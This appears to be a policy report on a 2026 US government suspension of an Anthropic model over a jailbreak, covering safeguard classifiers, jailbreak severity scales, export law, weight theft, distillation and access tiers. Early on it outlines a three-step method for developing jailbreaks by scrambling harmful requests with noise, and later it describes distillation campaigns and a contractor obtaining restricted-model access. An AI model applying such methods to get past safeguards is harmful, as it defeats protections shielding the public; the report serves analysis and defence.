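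Such attacks have become easier to develop. A refusal normally gives an attacker no clue about how close the attempt came to succeeding. In February 2026, the UK institute published a way to get that clue:

1. The attacker takes many harmful requests and scrambles them with random noise until some get past the safeguards.
2. The attacker adds extra text to the requests and keeps whatever wording gets more of them through.
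3. The attacker gradually removes the noise while improving the wording, until the requests are readable and still get through.

Anthropic thinks no developer can currently prevent every jailbreak. It argues that if the government had to withdraw any model with a narrow jailbreak, developers could hardly release new models.

### A stricter filter and what it costs

Anthropic responded to the Amazon report by training a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that monitors conversations and blocks dangerous ones. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

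A 1% failure rate would still be a problem if attackers could keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says the rare answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. It also monitors for repeated attacks, and keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days partly to do this. Keeping the data helps against attackers, but a hospital might not want its patient notes stored that long.

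The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, though Anthropic doesn't say how many more. Even a low false alarm rate can affect many people, because attackers are rare. If one request in 10,000 were malicious and the classifier wrongly blocked 1% of the others, it would block about 100 harmless requests for every malicious one.

CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. This doesn't necessarily contradict the NSA's finding that a bypass was possible, because a skilled attacker can still get past strong safeguards. The government had no agreed way to decide how much a particular bypass mattered.

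### Scoring a jailbreak

Anthropic has drafted a scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its levels run from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), each meant to be several times more serious than the last. Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria and add up the scores. They may then raise the level, for example if the flaw will take a long time to fix, but they may not lower it. CNAS proposes a similar test with slightly different criteria.

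| What the assessor asks | Anthropic's draft | CNAS's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| What can an attacker now do? | Capability gain over existing tools | "Unlocks": how dangerous the content is, and whether it was already available |
| How many kinds of task does it work on? | Breadth | Universality |
| How much work does an attack still take? | Ease of weaponization | – |
| Does it work beyond a single reply? | – | Depth |
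| How easily can others get hold of it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |

Anthropic's draft automatically rates a jailbreak CJS-0 if it provides no capability gain, whatever its other scores. Its example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell before anyone else knew of it would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0 today because every security scanner can detect the flaw.

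If Anthropic is right that other models could match everything in the Amazon report, that jailbreak would presumably score zero too. Critics could fairly object that the company wrote the scale after the dispute and that the scale supports its side. The moving baseline is also a weakness, because each powerful release makes the next one look less dangerous by comparison. Every jailbreak could therefore score low while attackers' abilities grew steadily.

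CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to score each reported attack. They would reproduce it, try it on other companies' models and base the response on the results, from a simple fix to cutting off public access. In June, such a test could have checked Anthropic's main claim before the government decided what to do.

### Which checks mattered

The global shutdown happened because Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. An IP address gives only a rough location, which users can disguise, and it doesn't reveal citizenship. The order barred foreign nationals even inside the United States, such as a Canadian in Boston. It also covered exports to every other country, so Anthropic would have needed a licence to serve an American in Paris.

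Anthropic could ask users for passports, but it couldn't do that for hundreds of millions of people in 90 minutes. Many people also use a model through another company's software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that a company's internal tools and automated agents may send requests to a model on behalf of foreign staff. If all the doctors at an American hospital use a summariser through one account, the developer can't see which of them are on temporary visas, though the hospital can check its employment records.

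The partial return on 26 June avoided the nationality problem by approving whole organisations, including their foreign employees. Mythos 5 returned first even though it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, so the decision must have depended heavily on who would use the model. Safeguards mattered more for Fable 5 because it was for the general public. Fable 5 returned only after Anthropic had built the new classifier and CAISI had tested it.

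This partly supports the idea that governments loosen restrictions when they get good evidence, but other things also changed during those 18 days. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes an official as saying on 12 June that the model should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks. Officials also complained that they had lost trust in Anthropic, and the final letter emphasised promises about the company's future conduct. Fortune (2026) reports that co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick, while Amodei took a hands-off role to reduce friction. The classifier and tests probably made it easier for the government to back down, but nobody outside the talks can tell whether they would have been enough without the promises.

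### Early access by agreement

Ten days before the order, President Trump had set up a voluntary system for checking new models. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) requires agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The NSA director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and may help choose those partners.

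The order also tells agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate, so it treats powerful models partly as tools for defense. However, a hospital can't tell in advance whether a model it wants will be covered, because the threshold is secret. RUSI contrasts this secrecy with the EU's AI Act, which states publicly when officials may demand access to a model.

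The text rules out using this system to create compulsory licensing. That didn't protect Anthropic, because Lutnick relied on export law instead. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it, but this didn't prevent the shutdown. Later in June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said this wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal".

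### Why published weights escape control

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within hours because it had kept the weights. A developer can't recall weights it has published, which is why the 2025 rule on exporting weights exempted open-weight models, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). American export law also has a general exception for published software.

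Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that governments can still act at certain chokepoints. The most obvious is before publication, when a single company holds the weights. Another is computing power, because the largest models need many chips to run well. Neither gives the US government much control over a Chinese developer that publishes its weights and serves users who already have chips.

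An online model may therefore be easier to restrict than an equally dangerous open-weight one, which gives buyers who want reliable access another reason to choose open weights.

### Controlled information in a model's answers

A single answer from a model can also break export rules. If a user abroad asks an American model how to design part of a missile's guidance system, the answer may be controlled technical data even though no person wrote it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes tests by the Law Reform Institute on models from four leading American developers. The testers asked plain questions and used no jailbreaks, and every model produced information that would probably count as controlled defence data in at least one category. They didn't build anything to check whether the information was correct.

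The developer of a private model is probably the exporter, since it decides who gets access. Civil penalties don't require intent, so a developer could be liable even if a user tricked the model. Developers can't always rely on the exceptions for public information, because a model may combine scattered public facts into something new, and it gives the result to one person instead of publishing it.

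Checking each answer before sending it would be very difficult. An expert may need hours to decide whether a technical document is controlled, and whether it requires a licence also depends on the reader's nationality and location. The same information may require no licence for a Canadian in Canada, require one for a South African in the United States, and be illegal to provide to a Russian in Russia. Even with a perfect nationality check, the developer would still have to classify the answer correctly.

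Blocking every technical subject that export law covers would make a model much less useful to engineers and scientists, who might switch to a Chinese one. Just Security recommends strict rules for the most dangerous subjects and more flexible rules for the rest, taking into account what foreign models can already provide. The problem is easier to manage inside AI developers, which can screen foreign staff and log their use of unreleased models, as defence companies and national laboratories do with other controlled technology.

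### What foreign buyers can do

Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to shut off access a "kill switch" and said it was a reason for Europe to have its own AI. Plans to reduce dependence on American AI were already under way. RUSI describes a European Commission package that includes support for European open-source tools and AI infrastructure, and a British plan for a "fully sovereign frontier AI model" involving BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK. Other regions have their own models, such as Latam-GPT in Latin America and SEA-LION in Southeast Asia.

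A British hospital with a British model would no longer depend on an American developer. It might still depend on American chips, and the model would have to be good enough to summarise the hospital's notes safely. RUSI acknowledges that full independence is hard to achieve. Still, domestic models address the risk that the American government will restrict access to Claude, which better evidence about Claude can't remove.

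Suppliers have tried to reassure buyers with promises. In 2025, Microsoft said it would go to court if a government ordered it to suspend its services in Europe. A promise like this may discourage such an order, but it wouldn't necessarily keep a hospital's service running if the order came. In June, Anthropic had to comply with an order within 90 minutes, and even a successful lawsuit would probably have taken longer than the 18-day shutdown.

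A substitute is more useful in an emergency if it has already been tested. Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available throughout, so a hospital that had already checked the model's summaries could have switched to it that night. Greenberg Traurig warns that before switching, a company may have to review its own policies, its promises to customers and the rules for its sector. A hospital should also keep a substitute from another developer, or an open-weight model on its own computers, in case the next order covers all of one company's models.

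### Whether the restriction was prudent

Defenders of the order can point out that officials had to act before they knew how serious the jailbreak was. The NSA had confirmed that a bypass was possible, and Anthropic itself had warned about what the underlying model could do without safeguards. The government could restore access within weeks, whereas nobody can easily undo a successful attack on a power grid. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, export lawyer Loveless sets out the legal case that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to control.

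Suppose the shutdown cost users $1 billion and helped prevent an attack that would have cost $50 billion. It was worthwhile if it lowered the chance of that attack by more than two percentage points. A reduction that large is plausible if Fable 5 offered hackers something new. If they could get the same help from GPT-5.5, which stayed online, the reduction was close to zero and the shutdown mostly hurt honest users, including those who used the models to defend computer systems.

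The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that a rule based on real security concerns would have applied to every comparable model. The choice of Anthropic as the target also made some observers suspect a link to its dispute with the Pentagon. Officials could answer that Anthropic was the company that had just released a new model and, in their view, refused to fix it.

Even if some restriction was prudent, this one was broader than the danger Lutnick described. He feared military intelligence agencies in a few countries, but he barred British hospitals and some of the engineers best placed to repair the safeguards. Barring only users in those few countries would have required checking only where users were. Spies could have evaded that check by disguising their internet address, but they could also have evaded the actual restriction by lying about their nationality.

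## Wide access and the protection of models

Even when a government cuts off foreign users, as the US government did in June 2026, a hostile state can still benefit from a model by stealing the weights, or by collecting the model's answers through other people's accounts and training its own model on them. Both methods, along with ordinary misuse, become easier as more sites host the model and more people use it. Verification can lower the risk of theft at each site, but every new site adds some risk.

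### Theft, misuse and distillation

Theft of the weights does the most lasting damage, because a thief can run the model without safeguards or monitoring and the developer can't take it back. The risk grows with the number of copies. The US think tank RAND (2024) lists extra, less secure copies among 38 ways to steal weights. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, an essay about the company's security promises, argues that weights are no more secure than the companies that host them. According to its *Risk Report* (2026), many of Anthropic's models run on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as its own service.

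Misuse through normal access requires only an account, so it grows with the number of users. If one user in a million were a serious attacker, a service with 100 million users would have 100 of them. The developer can at least monitor traffic and ban people. It is much less able to do this with downloadable weights, as the US telecommunications agency NTIA points out.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One suspected Russian spy had AI agents rebuild malware whenever a security product detected it. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters gang stole API keys. These codes identify a customer's software to an AI service, so an attacker with a stolen key looks like a paying customer at first. The criminals used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

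Distillation is hostile when a rival covertly trains its own model on the answers of a developer's model, often against the developer's terms. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), the quality of the copy depends partly on how many answers the rival collects and how much computing power it has.

Toner (2026) told the US Senate that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's models. CyberScoop reports that a later campaign, which Anthropic linked to Alibaba, peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of about 850 a day per account, or one every 100 seconds. A busy software agent could plausibly send as many, so the developer has to look for patterns across accounts.

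How much the rivals gained is less clear. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes most distillation as benign and the effect of the first three campaigns as very mixed. But even a mediocre copy can be dangerous. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* warns that a copy is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and that anyone can use it if the rival publishes the weights.

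Anthropic has tried to make Fable 5's answers less useful for training other models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's analysis of the company's report, describes two defences. The service shows only a summary of the model's reasoning, and a smaller model paraphrases much of what Fable writes between uses of its tools. In Anthropic's tests, the defences clearly reduced what other models gained in coding and cyberattacks from training on transcripts, but the results in biology were mixed. Anthropic calls the defences "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them. The defences also give honest customers less insight into how the model reached an answer.

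Limiting the number of answers probably wouldn't be enough to protect a model. Anthropic considers roughly 10,000 transcripts sufficient for a successful attack if they noticeably improve the rival's model. At the peak rate of the Alibaba-linked campaign, an attacker could collect them in eight hours, even if each contained 100 exchanges.

Rivals can also learn a developer's methods from its staff. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) identifies 44 ways to steal this know-how. Some of the know-how fits into a few lines of code or a brief conversation. The risk of such theft grows mainly with the number of employees and partners who know the methods. The main defence is to tell each person only what they need to know. Keeping these secrets from the most capable states could require restrictions on travel, remote work and communication.

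Blocking one way to obtain a model's capabilities can make another more attractive. Anthropic expects stricter customer checks and better defences against distillation to increase the incentive to steal model weights.

### How secure the weights are

RAND defines five security levels (SLs) by the kind of attacker a system could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Some of the protections |
|---|---|---|
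| SL1 | Amateurs | Ordinary commercial security products, a second proof of identity at login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Guarded data centres, tests by outside experts |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees | Few people with access, software that makes copying difficult |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in most of their operations | Confidential computing, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
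| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Weights on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers of security |

A frontier model's size helps protect it. Suppose the weights are two terabytes and the hardware lets only one megabyte leave each second. A thief would need about 23 days to copy them. But the same limit would allow only about 250 four-kilobyte replies a second, or 22 million a day. To serve ten times as many customers, the developer could raise the limit tenfold, which would cut the thief's time to just over two days. It could instead run ten copies, but a thief could steal any of them. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about whether such limits are practical.

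SL5 is the hardest security level to combine with wide access. At that level, the weights stay on the isolated network except when the model is serving customers. RAND said in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that ordinary products and methods couldn't defend an internet-connected system against a determined, capable state. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt at detailed requirements, and Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to meet them.

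Anthropic designed its current protections to stop criminals, activist hackers and corporate spies. In August 2026 it said that neither it nor any other frontier developer could reliably stop sophisticated insiders or states with newly discovered attacks. *Closing the AI Security Gap* similarly puts frontier companies at roughly SL3. In the talk *Security*, the researcher Lisa Thiergart gave a lower estimate, saying that most of these companies were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. Both estimates are outsiders' judgements, since the companies don't publish enough for anyone to check.

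The companies that host a model's weights are a particular weakness. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argued that Anthropic had promised to resist corporate spies at these companies and probably couldn't. Anthropic replied that in May 2025 it had excluded sophisticated insiders from the promise. The essay takes this to include executives at the hosts. If so, the promise doesn't cover a risk that would matter a great deal at a data centre in a country with its own reasons to want the model.

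Anthropic lists ten controls on its model weights, including a rule that two people must approve access. In the public version of its report, Anthropic leaves out the caveats on six of them and doesn't say which six. An auditor with access to the full version could judge the controls much better than a customer can.

### Making developers comply

Security costs money and slows research, so a developer may hesitate to spend more on it than its competitors do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends roughly SL4 security for the whole industry once models pass certain thresholds, such as the ability to replace scarce experts in developing new biological weapons. But the company won't commit to this on its own. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic thinks that it could fall behind if others don't match such commitments, and that this would be bad for safety.

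This is a reason to have a common rule. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares four approaches for AI, using lessons from seven American security regimes, including those for nuclear plants, chemical factories and health records.

| Approach | How someone checks the developer | Expected security | Burden on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards required by law | Inspections, audits and hacking tests by the government | High | High |
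| Authorisation to sell to federal agencies | An outside assessor and regular scans | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | An outside auditor and an industry committee | Medium to low | Low |
| Voluntary cooperation with the government | No common check | Low | Low |

Only the first approach would cover every developer of high-risk models, and it could make protection against hostile states a goal. But it could also keep small companies out of the market and slow American developers while Chinese ones face no similar rules. Mitch and colleagues think the choice depends mainly on how dangerous policymakers expect AI to become. Under the voluntary approach, the government could still share intelligence about attackers and help developers vet staff.

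Wide access would also require the rules to cover hosts. An American inspector can visit a developer in California, but may need a foreign government's permission to visit its partner's data centre in Jakarta. Export licences are one way to get that permission in advance, as KAUST's supervision arrangements show.

### Guarded and less guarded versions

A developer can reduce misuse without turning most customers away by selling a heavily guarded version of a model to the public and offering a less guarded one to vetted users. Anthropic did this with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and OpenAI's trusted access for cybersecurity follows the same principle.

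Anthropic deliberately set Fable's filters to block many requests that are probably harmless. This safety margin, as Anthropic calls it, is much larger than for any earlier model. An engineer who asks Fable to look for security holes in a hospital's software may therefore get an answer from an older model. Mythos could help, but in August it was still available only by invitation, through a programme called Project Glasswing.

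Access to Mythos depends mainly on whether the organisation is trustworthy and will use the model for defence. Claude Gov, a version for American national-security work, has stricter checks on individuals. Its users must have at least a Secret clearance and work on an accredited network. As of February 2026, Anthropic didn't monitor what they did with it, so it relied on the clearance for the assurance it gets from monitoring other users. The strictest tier excludes all outsiders. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August the company had no plans to release one of its strongest models.

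This kind of vetting probably favours large, well-known organisations. Nationality matters too, since a group of American organisations regained access to Mythos in June, before foreign partners did. A small hospital abroad may need more help with its defences than a big American bank, but it is less likely to get the better tool.

Vetting can also exclude many honest people because attackers are rare, which is also why filters block many harmless requests. If one among 10,000 applicants is an attacker, a check that rejects 20% of honest applicants turns away about 2,000 of them to stop at most one attacker. Some of those 2,000 would have used the model to defend computer systems.

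Vetting also fails if someone who was not vetted obtains access. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at data-labelling companies used a software flaw to obtain an API key, which gave them access to Mythos Preview, an earlier restricted model, for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of receiving an outside tip, and nobody took any model weights.

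A larger failure lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic left its biological filters off for about 50,000 people who rated its models' answers, and relied on outside vendors to vet the raters. The setting that switched off the filters also stopped the system from recording suspicious requests. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse. Still, far more people had unfiltered access than the company realised.

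A different objection to tiers, raised in the security blog, is that Mythos stays restricted even though the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.3 is, in the blogger's opinion, equally capable. If that is right, the restriction mainly burdens honest users. But if open-weight models are several months behind, as CAISI estimated in April, the restriction gives defenders those months to fix software before attackers have an equally capable model.

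### What an extra site costs

Access tiers do little to prevent theft, because the guarded and less guarded versions can share the same weights. Each extra host also adds risk. Suppose, for illustration, that ten independent sites each hold a copy of a model, and each has a 2% chance of theft in a year. The chance of at least one theft that year is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. A single theft is enough for the model to spread, because the thief can make more copies.

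If better hardware and regular checks halve the risk at each site, the total risk falls to about 10%. If the developer responds by opening ten more sites, it rises back to 18%.

| Sites | Yearly risk at each | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 18% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 20 | 1% | 18% |
| 20 | 2% | 33% |

Verification still helps in the third row, since twice as many sites have the model at the original level of risk. The developer can use the improvement to widen access, increase safety or do some of each. The last row shows the danger of relying too much on verification. If the developer doubles its sites and attackers then defeat the hardware, the risk is higher than it was before verification.

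A careless host can also cancel the benefit. Ten sites with a 1% chance of theft each and one with a 10% chance have a combined risk of about 19%, so finding the worst host matters more than making a good one slightly better. Sites that run the same software also aren't fully independent. If a single flaw would open all of them and there were no other way in, the chance of a theft would stay at 2% no matter how many sites there were. The real figure is probably between 2% and the figure for fully independent sites.

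Many new customers can use the model over the internet, so they don't need a new site nearby. The trade-off between wide access and protecting the model is worst for buyers who want a copy in their own country, whether because patient notes can't leave the country or because they fear that the US government will cut off their access.

### Restrict, spread or verify

*The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024) describes two opposing views in American policy. Supporters of control want to keep the most advanced chips and model weights within a small group of close allies. They expect AI to change the balance of military and economic power within a few years. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, asked whether America wanted such important infrastructure under the control of a "capricious Middle Eastern dictatorship". A host government could steal weights from a local data centre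 or seize the building, as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956. Supporters also argue that a race with fewer competitors leaves more time for safety testing.

Supporters of diffusion want American companies to sell quickly and widely. Once a country has built its services on one supplier's cloud, switching is expensive, so the first supplier has an advantage. They warn that restrictions help competitors, as American controls on commercial satellites may have done. Some accept limited controls on chips, but almost all oppose controls on software. The researcher Dean Ball calls export controls, especially on models, "a losing recipe" for keeping America's lead.

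In an essay for IFP, Ammann and Dalrymple take a third view, that verification would make it safe to spread AI. American companies could export models that run only on chips able to prove that the safeguards are intact. Ammann and Dalrymple write that this would let governments "escape" the trade-off between diffusion and security. The example of the ten sites supports a weaker claim, that verification allows more access for a given risk.

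Winter-Levy also describes a strategy of leverage, or using access to American AI to obtain political and technical concessions. The KAUST and G42 deals resemble both this strategy and verification, because the buyers accepted controls in return for chips.

These camps disagree partly about values and partly about facts, including how soon AI will be powerful enough to justify strict controls. Events since 2024 favour those who expected this soon. According to Axios, OpenAI was slowing the release of its next model in August 2026 because it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities.

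They also disagree about whether China can replace American suppliers. Winter-Levy wrote in 2024 that China was unlikely to export many advanced chips because it couldn't make enough for itself. Chinese companies have since competed in other ways, including by offering cloud services abroad and free open-weight models that American companies use. This supports the case for spreading American AI, at least for products that China can match.

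A third disagreement is whether anyone can protect a frontier model in a building that a foreign partner controls. For now, developers' own accounts of their security support the advocates of control. The case for verification depends on hardware that nobody has yet built and tested against attacks by a state.

Nobody knows how much of a model's ability a rival can copy from its answers. If a rival can copy most of it, keeping the weights in America or locking them inside special chips abroad protects less than advocates of control hope. A developer would then have to limit who can use the model, even if its weights were perfectly secure.
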